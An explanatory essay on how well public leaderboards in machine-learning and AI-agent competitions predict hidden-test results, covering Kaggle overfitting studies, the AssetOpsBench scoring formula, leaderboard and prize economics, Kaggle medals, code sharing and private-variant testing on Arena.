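After a competition closes, the host releases the private scores, so outsiders can check how misleading the public leaderboard was. If teams overfitted to the public test set, their private scores should be clearly lower than their public ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores for 120 Kaggle competitions.

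### What 120 Kaggle competitions showed

In all 120 contests, entrants sorted examples into categories, and each contest drew at least 1,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. For each one, they plotted every submission's public accuracy against its private accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two rose together almost one for one, even in one with over 35,000 submissions.

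Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions separately, because the best submissions had usually had the most opportunity to adapt to the public set. The gaps between public and hidden test scores varied more in this group but were still small. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, the top submissions scored about one percentage point higher on the public set than on the hidden one.

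The strictest test used a submission's total number of mistakes to calculate how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap between public and private scores at least as large as the real one. In most of the largest contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. Some mild overfitting may therefore have occurred, although with nearly 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is too large to attribute to chance.

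Five of the accuracy contests had much larger average gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. In one, on recognising surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the public and private sets were not random samples of the same data. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 examples, and two had private sets of 209 and 100. Roelofs and colleagues did not count any of the five as overfitting. They suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for an accuracy contest.

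They think the results were good because genuine improvement was easier than substantial overfitting. They studied scores rather than ranks because closely matched teams can swap many places through luck alone. Bönisch and Losaria describe a Kaggle contest in which some of the public top 100 fell sharply, while teams that had avoided tuning to the public leaderboard rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

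Most contests for agents look more like the five exceptions than the other 29. For an entry that gets 70% right, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 examples, 6 points on 58 tasks and 14 points on 11. An agent's score can also vary between runs, unlike the score of an uploaded file of predictions. Organisers often write agent tasks by hand, so the hidden tasks may be of a different kind from the public ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one prizewinner in the ARC-AGI-3 contest reported that checks on the public games were not a reliable guide to the leaderboard.

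### A contest with 11 public and 11 hidden scenarios

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge tested agents that help maintain industrial equipment. A typical request was to list the faults that a cooling machine's temperature sensors could detect. The contest ran on Codabench for seven and a half weeks in autumn 2025. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of it.

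Every agent used the language model Llama 3 70B. In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompt and code that turned a request into a plan, and the host's software carried out the plan. In the execution track, the host kept the planning the same for every team, and teams wrote the code that carried out the plan. The public score was the percentage of 11 scenarios that an agent completed, so each was worth 9.09 points. Teams never saw the scenarios. After the deadline, the organisers ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden scenarios.

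Of 149 registered teams, 24 had a public score above zero, and only 11 had scores in both tracks and received a final rank. The teams made 300 submissions, of which 234 finished, 53 failed, 9 were cancelled and 4 were still running when the competition closed. Patel and colleagues attribute the 53 failures to packaging and format errors, which used up part of a team's allowance of 50 attempts without testing its agent.

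The table compares the public and hidden scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The intervals come from a standard approximation, not from Patel and colleagues, and they are rough because there are so few teams and so many ties.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03% | 54.55% |
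| Average hidden score | 42.73% | 53.15% |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

An appendix reports a correlation of 0.62 for planning, with a p-value consistent with a calculation that used only the 11 ranked teams. Either way, a high public rank in planning was a useful but imperfect predictor of hidden rank.

### Why planning scores fell

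The average planning score fell by 11.3 points from the public to the hidden tests, slightly more than one scenario is worth. Overfitting is one possible cause. Another is that the organisers chose each team's best public entry, whose score may have been partly luck.

The highest achievable score was also lower on the hidden scenarios. Agents almost never completed three of the 11 public scenarios, and the highest public score in either track, 72.73%, matches completing the other eight. Four of the 11 hidden scenarios were never completed in any run, so no entry could score above 63.64%. A team with the highest public score would therefore complete at least one fewer scenario on the hidden set.

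One of those four scenarios looks suspicious. Agents had to say what types of time-series analysis the system supported, and all 35 runs scored zero on every quality criterion, even clarity. On a similar public question, 79% of runs succeeded. Patel and colleagues interpret the zeros as the agents declining to act, but a fault in the task or the scorer would produce the same scores.

The lower ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, because execution entries faced the same 11 hidden scenarios and fell by only 1.4 points on average. Teams submitted more often in the planning track, which gave them more chances to get lucky and to overfit. The scores alone are not enough to separate the effects of luck and overfitting.

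The public planning scores also did little to distinguish the best methods. An entry with only cosmetic changes to the organisers' starter code scored 72.73%, the same as entries with prompts about five and twelve times as long. Patel and colleagues suggest that prompts with worked examples carried over better to the hidden scenarios than loops in which the agent reviews and rewrites its plan. But their suggestion is based largely on one entry that lost one scenario and another that lost two. An entry they judged equivalent to the starter code also lost two.

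Elsewhere, they conclude that the agents had not overfitted, because the average completion rate was 43% on the public scenarios and 47% on the hidden ones. That comparison is misleading because the public average covers about 244 runs per scenario from the whole competition, including weak early attempts. The hidden average covers only 35 runs per scenario, roughly the number of best entries the organisers had selected.

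### Did public execution scores mean nothing?

The results do not establish Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance. Their p-value of 0.71 means only that a correlation this far from zero would be common if the two were unrelated. With 13 teams, the interval includes both a strong negative correlation and a moderate positive one of 0.45.

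A correlation that high may be close to the most that such short tests could produce. Based on how often agents completed each scenario, luck would give an average agent's score a standard deviation of about 1.2 scenarios. Suppose the teams' true abilities had a standard deviation of one scenario. The expected correlation between public and hidden scores would then be:

1² / (1² + 1.2²) = 0.41

This calculation treats the results on different scenarios as independent. Reliably detecting a correlation of about 0.4 takes nearly 50 teams, so a study of 13 teams would probably miss it.

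Some individual results changed a lot. The public leader in execution completed eight public scenarios but only five hidden ones, while two other teams went from five to seven. But such changes are not very surprising under the random-division test that Roelofs and colleagues used. If the 22 scenarios, 13 of which the leader completed, were divided at random into two sets of 11, the leader's totals for the two sets would differ by at least three 39% of the time.

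The difference between the two tracks is harder to attribute to chance. Assuming the tracks are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.69 and −0.13 only about 1% to 2% of the time, so public scores were probably a worse guide in execution than in planning. A company choosing an execution agent from this contest would have had no good reason to pick the public leader, but the result doesn't show that public scores for such agents are generally worthless.

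### How the scoring formula chose the winner

The organisers did not rank teams on hidden scores alone. They combined the public score, the hidden score and a semantic matching score called t-match:

track score = 0.6 × public + 0.3 × hidden + 0.1 × t-match

final score = 0.4 × planning track + 0.6 × execution track

The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1, so it could add at most 0.1 points per track instead of the intended 10. In practice, it added no more than about 0.05.

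The winning team, Smart Maintenance Crew, shows the effect. Its published track scores imply t-match values of about 0.35 and 0.45, which gives:

planning: 0.6 × 71.43 + 0.3 × 45.45 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 56.53

execution: 0.6 × 72.73 + 0.3 × 45.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 57.32

final: 0.4 × 56.53 + 0.6 × 57.32 = 57.00

WaterLevel came second with 56.78. If the organisers had multiplied t-match by 100 to put it on the same scale as the rest, WaterLevel would have won by 0.126 points.

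The error also affected third place. Without t-match, LostSouls and BlueCube had the same final score, apart from rounding. The official results put LostSouls ahead by 0.001 points.

The ranking also depended on how the two tracks were weighted. WaterLevel was 3.5 points better in planning and Smart Maintenance Crew was 2.7 points better in execution, so Smart Maintenance Crew would finish ahead only if execution counted for more than about 56% of the total. The organisers had chosen 60% because they considered execution harder and more important in real use. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won by 0.398 points.

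Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking for 80 combinations of track weights and t-match scales. The official winner stayed first in only 44% of them. On average, about four in five pairs of teams kept the same order, so the ranking as a whole was more stable than first place. The 44% depends on which combinations are included, and these ranged from counting only planning to counting only execution, so it is not the probability that the right team won. But the changes that matter most here, equal weights and a corrected unit, are ordinary choices.

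Smart Maintenance Crew's official winning margin of 0.227 points was also smaller than the value of any single scenario. A hidden planning scenario, which counted least, was worth 1.09 points (0.4 × 0.3 × 9.09). The winner's public planning score of 71.43% is odd, because it matches five scenarios out of seven but no whole number out of 11. With seven out of 11, Smart Maintenance Crew would have finished on about 55.1, behind WaterLevel.

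The formula's largest effect comes from the deliberate decision to give public scores twice the weight of hidden ones. With only the hidden scores and the same track weights, BlueCube would have had 60.0 points, WaterLevel 54.5 and Smart Maintenance Crew 45.5. The official winner would have finished third at best. A hidden test offers limited protection against overfitting if public scores still carry two-thirds of the weight on completed scenarios.

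*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that in other public results for language-model agents, a slightly higher rank was often not enough evidence that one agent was better than another, and a different scoring rule could change which agent came first.

### Hundreds of questions instead of 11

Scores are less noisy in competitions with a few hundred hidden questions, but teams near the top can still change places. The WattBot 2025 Challenge asked for systems that answer about 300 technical questions on AI's energy use from 32 documents. Two-thirds of the questions counted towards the public leaderboard and the rest towards the private one. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compares the two leaderboards for all 66 teams.

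The paper's own team won on both leaderboards, scoring 0.902 on the public questions and 0.861 on the private ones. Seven of the public top ten stayed in the private top ten, but their order changed a lot. The team in fifth place fell to 17th, while the teams in 21st and 20th rose to second and third. Among the public top ten, the correlation between public and private rank was only about 0.38.

The ten public leaders scored an average of 3.2 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 1.1 points lower for the whole field. Overfitting could explain the larger drop, but the highest public scores also tend to be partly due to luck. For a system that gets 85% of such questions right, the gap between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points from the random choice of questions alone, which is more than the leaders' average drop.

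Thousands of teams had similar scores in the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, held on Kaggle in 2026. Entrants submitted adapters (small sets of extra weights) for one 30-billion-parameter model, rather than full agents, and the model then solved logic and number puzzles. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), by Harsh Patel, an entrant, describes the results.

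The winner scored 0.92, and only two of the 4,355 teams reached 0.90. Further down, 2,236 teams scored at least 0.85 but only 66 scored at least 0.87, so about half the field lay within two percentage points. The hidden set had about 500 puzzles, and every score that Harsh Patel lists is a multiple of 0.004, which suggests that the set was split into two parts of 250. On 250 puzzles, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a chance difference of one standard error could move a team by around 2,000 places. The winner's lead over the middle of the field was about three standard errors.

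Harsh Patel reports these public and private scores for seven submissions:

| Submission | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Reference adapter | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| v17 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| v18 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| EXP-138 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Unnamed, 6 June | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| v15 | 0.828 | 0.840 |
| v6_7 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

One competitor's submission with the best private score ranked only fourth on the public list, so he did not select it as a final entry. He describes the order as inverted and says that the reference adapter, which he used for comparison, had overfitted to the public puzzles. The figures do not establish either claim. The rank correlation across the seven submissions is positive, at about 0.28, and rises to about 0.70 without the reference adapter. That adapter lost 2.4 points, or six puzzles, but chance alone would give such gaps a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

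The competition's forum contained better evidence of possible overfitting. The examples given were not enough to solve some puzzles, so a model needed a default guess for them. Entrants discussed a default that raised the public score but lowered the private one.

NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* mentions an entrant's finding that the same submission's score could vary by a few points when resubmitted, even though the host had turned off random word choice. It also describes a team that checked its work on the full training set and by puzzle type, then came second on the public leaderboard and sixth on the private one.

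Public and private scores can agree much more closely. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) lists one entrant's submissions to a 2026 contest, with 6,299 teams, on detecting knee abnormalities in medical scans. Six of these submissions had public scores from 0.735 to 0.957. All six scored 0.015 to 0.022 lower on the private set and stayed in the same order. A nearly uniform drop suggests that the private scans were slightly harder and would hardly affect the ranking.

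A team can sometimes choose its final entry without relying on the public score. In the Nemotron challenge, the same programs had generated the hidden puzzles and 9,500 public training puzzles with answers. Harsh Patel could therefore set aside some training puzzles, at least 100 for most types, as his own test. Such a test can be larger than the public leaderboard's 250 puzzles and can show which types an adapter fails on. It works only when the practice tasks resemble the hidden ones, which entrants in the AssetOpsBench challenge could not check.

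## What do live rankings, prizes and medals do to competitors' effort?

Teams use the public leaderboard to decide whether to keep working, even when it is a poor guide to the final result. Suppose the railway company offers $10,000 to the winner, and another round of work on an agent costs a team $200 in time and computing. That is worthwhile only if it raises the team's chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. A team will probably carry on if it is one claim behind the leader but give up if it is twenty behind.

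Without a leaderboard, teams would have to guess how they compare with their rivals. A team far behind might keep going because it doesn't know how badly it is doing, and a team close to the lead might stop because it wrongly thinks its score is good enough to win. A live ranking therefore increases some teams' effort and reduces others'. Economists have tried to measure the overall effect, and some have found an increase, some a decrease and some no detectable change.

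### Evidence from Kaggle

In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2020), Lemus and Marshall studied 57 Kaggle contests from 2010 to 2016 with an average prize of about $30,000. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2021.

Teams that fell behind were more likely to quit. Each standard deviation between a team's score and the leader's added 2.8 percentage points to the chance that the team would never submit again. Part of this is because weaker teams tend to both trail and quit sooner. Lemus and Marshall found that distance from the leader made practically no difference for teams that reached the top quarter of scores, while each standard deviation added 1.4 points for the other teams.

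When someone raised the top score noticeably, total submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more. Some of those teams may have reached the top ten because they kept submitting, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so the data alone cannot show what would have happened without one. Lemus and Marshall therefore built a model of how a team decides:

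1. Teams join at random times. Some are of a stronger type and tend to get higher scores.
2. After each submission, a team learns what the next one would cost. It continues if the expected gain in prize money is larger than the cost, and otherwise quits for good.
3. With a leaderboard, the team bases this decision on everyone's scores. Without one, it sees only its own scores and stops when they pass a certain threshold.

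They estimated the costs and the spread of scores for each contest, using only the strongest quarter of teams, and then calculated what those teams would do if the leaderboard were hidden. On average, hiding it would reduce submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%. The stronger type of team accounted for the drop. The effect varied a lot between contests, and in about a fifth of them the model predicted a better top score without a leaderboard.

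In the model, prize money is the only reward. The estimated average cost of a submission is $171, and in most of the contests the teams together spent more than the prize was worth. If people also compete for medals or practice, they will accept higher costs than the prize money alone would justify, so the true costs are probably higher than estimated.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They divided 220 students into 44 groups of five and gave each group its own ten-day Kaggle contest. The students worked on a simple prediction problem, and the winner of each contest got a $50 gift card. Half the groups, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. Those groups made about 39 submissions on average, compared with 8 in the other groups, and their winning scores were better.

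That difference is far larger than the model's 21%. One possible reason is that students without a leaderboard may not have seen even their own scores, since Lemus and Marshall describe those groups as getting no feedback. Someone who can't tell whether a change helped has little reason to submit another. So the experiment is good evidence that some kind of feedback increases effort, but weaker evidence that seeing rivals' scores does.

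### When a leaderboard reduces effort

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha more directly tested the effect of seeing rivals' scores in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (2022; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025). Two players competed in a laboratory game for ten rounds. In each round, a player could pay $1 to draw a random score, which averaged 8 but was occasionally much higher. The player with the best score at the end won $10. Players saw only their own scores in one version of the game, and also saw the highest score so far in the other.

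The last round shows how a leaderboard can reduce effort. The chance that a new draw beats a leading score of s is:

p = e^(−s/8)

For the player who is behind, a draw is worth $10 × p, so paying $1 for it makes sense only if p is above 10%, which requires the leading score to be below 18.4.

The leader has less to gain from a new draw, which helps only if the other player also draws and beats the old leading score, and the leader's new score is higher still. The chance of this is p × p × ½, so the draw is worth $1 only if p is above 45%, which means a leading score below 6.4. When the leading score is between 6.4 and 18.4, only the player who is behind should draw, and when it is higher, neither player should.

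Players who see only their own scores cannot make these distinctions. In theory, each should keep drawing until their score reaches about 12.2. A player with 10 would therefore draw again in the last round, whether they were already winning or the other player had 20 and they had only an 8% chance of catching up. A leaderboard would save the player a dollar in either case, but the organiser would get fewer attempts.

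Hudja and colleagues tested the prediction on 96 students, and then on another 172 in games with four players and a $30 prize. Every student played eight contests of each kind. The table shows the total number of draws per contest.

| | Own scores only | With leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, predicted | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Two players, observed | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Four players, predicted | 26.2 | 21.4 |
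| Four players, observed | 18.8 | 14.9 |

In both games, the students drew less when they could see the leading score. In the two-player game, the average winning score was also lower. Much of the reduction came from leaders drawing less often. Halfway through the two-player contests, leaders with a score of 15 or less drew 21% of the time if they knew they were ahead and 42% if they didn't.

In the two-player game, players who were behind a high score gave up less readily than the theory predicted. In the last round, when the leading score was above 15, they drew 39% of the time rather than the predicted 21%. But when the leading score was 15 or less, so that another draw was always worth the dollar, they drew only 63% of the time. In the four-player game, players who were behind generally drew less often than predicted. Among them, students who had seemed reluctant to waste money already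 spent in a separate test drew more than the others.

### Why the studies disagree

Both studies deal with contests that end on a fixed date, so a deadline alone cannot explain the difference. The number of chances teams have before the deadline matters more. In a game of only ten rounds, a player who falls behind has little time to catch up. Hudja and colleagues calculate that with enough rounds, their prediction would reverse and the leaderboard would increase the number of draws. A typical Kaggle contest in Lemus and Marshall's data lasted nearly three months, and the stronger teams averaged 40 submissions each.

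The studies also make different assumptions about the competitors. In Hudja and colleagues' laboratory game, the players are equally able and all start together. In Lemus and Marshall's model, new teams keep arriving, and some are stronger than others, so a leader has more reason to worry about being overtaken. A leader in the laboratory game could also stop and start again later, as real Kaggle teams can. In the model, a team that stops cannot return, so a leader has to keep working to protect a lead.

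A third study, *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025), found no clear effect in either direction. Two players spent money in two stages, and the one who spent more in total won a prize. Neither got any money back. In theory, the players' combined spending should equal the value of the prize on average, whatever they learn about each other after the first stage. Players in the laboratory spent more than that, but their total spending did not differ detectably between four feedback rules. The game is a less natural model of developing an agent because luck plays no part in how effort turns into results.

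For a long, open contest, Lemus and Marshall's estimate is probably the better guide, because it comes from such contests. A host planning a weekend event for a few evenly matched teams should give more weight to the laboratory results. Lemus and Marshall also found that a leaderboard helped more when submissions took a lot of work relative to the prize and when the strong teams' scores varied widely. If another attempt takes almost no work, a team can keep trying whatever the leaderboard shows. Their data end in 2016, and coding agents have since made many kinds of attempt much easier, so the effect may now be smaller than 21%.

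### Paying prizes before the deadline

A host can also change when it pays out. Lemus and Marshall (2023) argue in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2025, that a single final prize discourages teams early in the contest, because they expect rivals to overtake them later, and again near the end, when the leading score may be too high to beat. An earlier prize reduces the first problem but can make the second worse, because it brings forward good submissions and leaves less money for the end.

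Suppose a team has time for two attempts at a $10,000 prize. Each attempt costs $1,500 and has a 10% chance of beating the eventual winning score. An attempt is then worth only $1,000, so the team never starts. Now suppose the host moves $3,000 into a prize for reaching an easier target, which the team has a 40% chance of hitting. The first attempt is now worth:

0.4 × $3,000 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $1,900

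The team therefore makes one attempt. But if an attempt cost $800, the team would make up to two under the original rule and only one with the split prize. This is because a second attempt would be worth only $700 once the first target was already won or out of reach.

Lemus and Marshall used data on the top ten teams in each of the 57 Kaggle contests to simulate several such rules. The table shows the average change in the number of submissions compared with a single final prize. In the first column, the host adjusts the rule to suit each contest. In the second, the host has to use the same prize sums, dates and target score for every contest.

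| Prize rule | Adjusted to each contest | Same in every contest |
|---|---|---|
| Two prizes for the current leader, at equal intervals | +13% | +13% |
| Six prizes for the current leader, at equal intervals | +31% | +30% |
| Whole prize to the first team to reach a target score | +31% | −85% |
| One prize for a target score and one for the final leader | +37% | +8% |

Combining a target with a final prize works best if the host knows how hard the problem is. Otherwise, several prizes for the current leader are much safer, because a target that is too easy uses up the money early and one that is too hard gives nobody a reason to try. Even the best rule raised the top score by only about 0.05 standard deviations, so most of the extra submissions did not improve on what the host already had. Lemus and Marshall estimate that with that rule, a host could get the same results as before for about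 half the prize money.

They then tried two of these ideas on 405 students in 81 groups of five. Every group had 11 days and $100 in prizes. In one third of the groups, the final leader won all the money. In another third, whoever led after day nine won $30, and in the last third, the first person to reach a target score won $30. In both of these designs, the rest went to the final leader.

The target prize reduced the winning entry's error by about a third of the average, a result that was narrowly significant at the 5% level. The prize for leading after day nine had no detectable effect on the winning score. Neither prize clearly changed the total number of submissions, but both seemed to move some of the work earlier. Lemus and Marshall set the target using results from an earlier group that had solved the same problem, which a host with a new problem could not do.

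ARC Prize's 2026 contest for game-playing agents also awarded milestone prizes before the deadline. Besides affecting effort, an early prize can make methods public while other competitors still have time to use them.

### What Kaggle's points reward

Most competitors have little chance of winning money. In a field of 1,000 teams, perhaps three will be paid, but many more can earn points and medals. According to Yao, a competitor receives the following points for a result:

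points = (100,000 / √(team members)) × rank^(−0.75) × log₁₀(1 + log₁₀(teams)) × e^(−days/500)

Days are counted from the deadline. For someone who wins alone against 1,000 teams, the third factor is log₁₀(1 + 3), or 0.602, and the other adjustments are all 1, so the win is worth about 60,200 points. The table gives the points for lower ranks, for the same result a year later, and for each member of a two-person team.

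| Rank among 1,000 teams | Solo, at the deadline | Solo, a year later | Each of two members, at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60,200 | 29,000 | 42,600 |
| 2nd | 35,800 | 17,300 | 25,300 |
| 10th | 10,700 | 5,200 | 7,600 |
| 100th | 1,900 | 900 | 1,300 |

The formula strongly favours the very top. Moving from second to first gains 24,400 points, more than twice what a tenth-place finish earns, while moving from 11th to tenth gains only about 700. This can make it sensible to take risks. A competitor sure of finishing tenth would earn more on average, about 12,900 points, with an unusual method that had a one-in-five chance of winning and would otherwise finish 200th.

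Such gambles may be useful to the host, which usually wants one excellent solution more than many good ones. But they also make a competitor's points depend heavily on luck in the choice of hidden tasks. In the AssetOpsBench contest, an error in the scale of one small component decided first place, which would earn about 70% more points than second under Kaggle's formula.

The number of teams matters much less. A win against 10,000 teams earns only 16% more than a win against 1,000. This gives people some reason to enter smaller contests, where a high rank may be easier to reach.

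Each member of a two-person team gets 71% of the points a solo competitor would get for the same rank, so the team's combined total is higher. Someone who would finish tenth alone gains from joining a partner if the pair finishes sixth or better. Points also halve about every 346 days, so a competitor who wants to stay high in the ranking has to keep entering competitions.

Kaggle's tiers, by contrast, are based on medals earned over a lifetime and never expire. An Expert needs two medals, a Master needs a gold and two more medals of at least silver, and a Grandmaster needs five golds, including one won alone. The solo requirement limits how far anyone can rise by joining strong teams. But because the tier is permanent, the title itself gives a Grandmaster no reason to keep competing.

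### How quickly medals lose their value

Yao measured how well these credentials predict later results, using 444,698 entries by individuals in 214 upload and code competitions from 2018 to 2025. Yao credited every member of a team with the team's result. The study compared people within the same contest by their final rank on the hidden test.

Before ChatGPT's release, a competitor who had won one medal in the past year typically finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than one with no medals. An older medal added only about one or two points. Medals from the previous year accounted for 99% of the whole medal record's predictive power before ChatGPT's release and 95% from 2023 onwards.

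The cause of the decline is uncertain. People with recent medals may still be practising while others have lost interest, or the tools and problems may have changed. A tier based on old medals is therefore weak evidence of current performance. From 2023 onwards, 26% of entries by people with a tier came from those whose medals were all more than a year old.

Yao also built an index that gives recent medals more weight. Its weights came only from contests before ChatGPT, but it still predicted later results slightly better than the lifetime tiers did. The tiers were a weak predictor, explaining 4.7% of the variation within contests, and the index explained 5.3%, about 13% more. Kaggle's points did no better than the tiers, at 4.4%, even though they are designed to decay over time.

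An employer's choice between index and tier depends on what kind of candidate it wants. The top 10% of entrants by index had a slightly better average result than the top 10% by tier, but fewer of them finished in the top tenth of a contest (29.5%, compared with 31.8%). A narrow selection by tier is mostly Masters and Grandmasters, who have already finished near the top several times. Yao therefore suggests showing a measure of recent performance next to the lifetime tier.

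Medals from upload competitions lost 82% of their predictive value between the two periods, while medals from code competitions became slightly more informative. Yao attributes about half of the decline to the age of the upload medals, because Kaggle had moved to code competitions and was awarding few new ones for uploads. AI making upload competitions too easy therefore doesn't explain the whole decline.

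These findings concern only prediction. Yao did not test whether people would compete more often if Kaggle displayed recent results more prominently. The study also excludes simulation competitions, so a medal won on a live ladder might keep its predictive value for a longer or shorter time.

### Sharing code or keeping it secret

A competitor who publishes a good method during a contest helps rivals catch up. Under Kaggle's points formula, leaders can lose far more from this than everyone else. In a field of 1,000, a solo leader who drops to tenth because nine teams copied the method loses about 49,500 points, and possibly the prize money. Someone who falls from 300th to 400th loses about 160 points. For that person, thanks from other users, useful corrections or an employer's attention could easily be worth more.

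Lemus and Marshall found no sign in their 57 contests that competitors hid breakthroughs until the last day. Large improvements in the top score arrived at a steady rate. A team learns how good its work is only by submitting it, so waiting delays that feedback. Daily limits also prevent a team from saving all its attempts for the end. Teams that show a high score on the leaderboard can still keep their code private.

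The Nemotron challenge, in which entrants trained adapters to solve puzzles, produced over 1,000 discussion posts. NVIDIA, which ran it with Kaggle, reports that some of the most valuable contributions came from people who never ranked near the top. They shared scripts, notes on failed experiments and fixes for technical problems. This fits the idea that they had little to lose by sharing, but it may also reflect that far more people are outside the top places than in them.

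One strong method did become public in time for others to use it. Tong Hui Kang's work for the contest's Open Progress Prize showed how to shorten the model's reasoning to fit the length limit. On puzzles about manipulating strings of bits, the method avoided long searches through every possibility but kept the steps the model needed. According to NVIDIA, the top three teams all built on this approach with more compact ways of writing the data.

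A prize for open work makes sense if the sponsor cares more about improving methods than finding the best competitor. But shared methods make the final ranking harder to interpret. The winners' scores in the Nemotron challenge partly reflect Kang's work, and widespread copying may help explain why so many teams finished with nearly equal scores.

Sharing is common in other contests too. For *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 12,951 discussions and 15,733 code notebooks that people had published before the deadlines of 75 Kaggle contests, an average of about 170 discussions and 210 notebooks per contest. The collection, called MLE-Live, also records votes, public scores and the authors' tiers, so an AI agent can use the same clues as a human reader to decide what to copy.

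Li and colleagues built CoMind, a group of AI agents that works with this material. Some of the agents read popular discussions and high-scoring notebooks, judge their strengths and weaknesses, and propose new combinations. Others write and test the code. In eight contests that were still open, CoMind beat an average of 92.6% of human competitors. On the 75 past contests, it reached medal level in 36%, against 34% for the next best agent. The agents used different language models and designs, so this comparison does not show how much CoMind gained from other people's code.

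Agents that read everything on a forum could weaken competitors' incentive to share. A rival once had to find a useful notebook among hundreds, understand it and adapt it, which gave its author some protection. If many teams have agents that do this within hours, a leader who publishes early will lose the advantage sooner. Hosts that want methods to circulate during a contest may then have to pay for them, as the hosts of the Nemotron challenge did.

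## Can a developer gain rank by entering many versions or tuning to the test?

A developer can gain rank by entering several versions of a model, even identical ones, without breaking any rule. The best-studied case is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LM Arena), which ranks models by visitors' votes and does not run submitted agent code. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates to 4 June 2026, also ranks models, using signals from visitors' sessions with agents, such as whether visitors download the files. Findings from Arena therefore apply to ladders of submitted agents only where the same mechanism operates.

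### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several unreleased models at once under anonymous labels and published a score only for the version they chose to release. From January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their model to visitors less often than its rivals.

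Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. When a model plays opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its rating on the Elo scale is roughly:

(400 / ln 10) × 2/√votes = 347/√votes

With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena asks for, the standard error of a rating is 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points above their true rating. That can lift a model many places, because the leading models have similar ratings. At one point in early 2026, the top model beat the 20th in 58% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of only 56 points.

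Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Even so, a developer free to publish only the higher score would have gained four places.

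They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good enough to release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. Private testing can therefore help a developer find a version that voters like or one that got a lucky score.

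Private variants also give a developer more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka.

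Researchers trained a model on different mixtures of examples to see whether Arena data helps. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges answers to 500 fixed prompts. The experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it did not measure how many places a developer would gain with human voters.

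### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It said larger companies tested more models because they made more, and added that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from privately testing 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points from 10. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated variants differed, and that the result depended on this choice.

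Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce that gain, since the formula above gives 14 points for the best of 50 identical models. The simulation also included real differences between variants, so the two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena considers gains from real differences desirable, and said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that helping developers match millions of people's preferences was a good thing.

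The part of the gain that came from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If 1,000 testing votes overstate a rating by 22 points and the model then collects 2,000 fresh votes, the combined rating is about 7 points too high. Leaving out the testing votes would remove the bias immediately.

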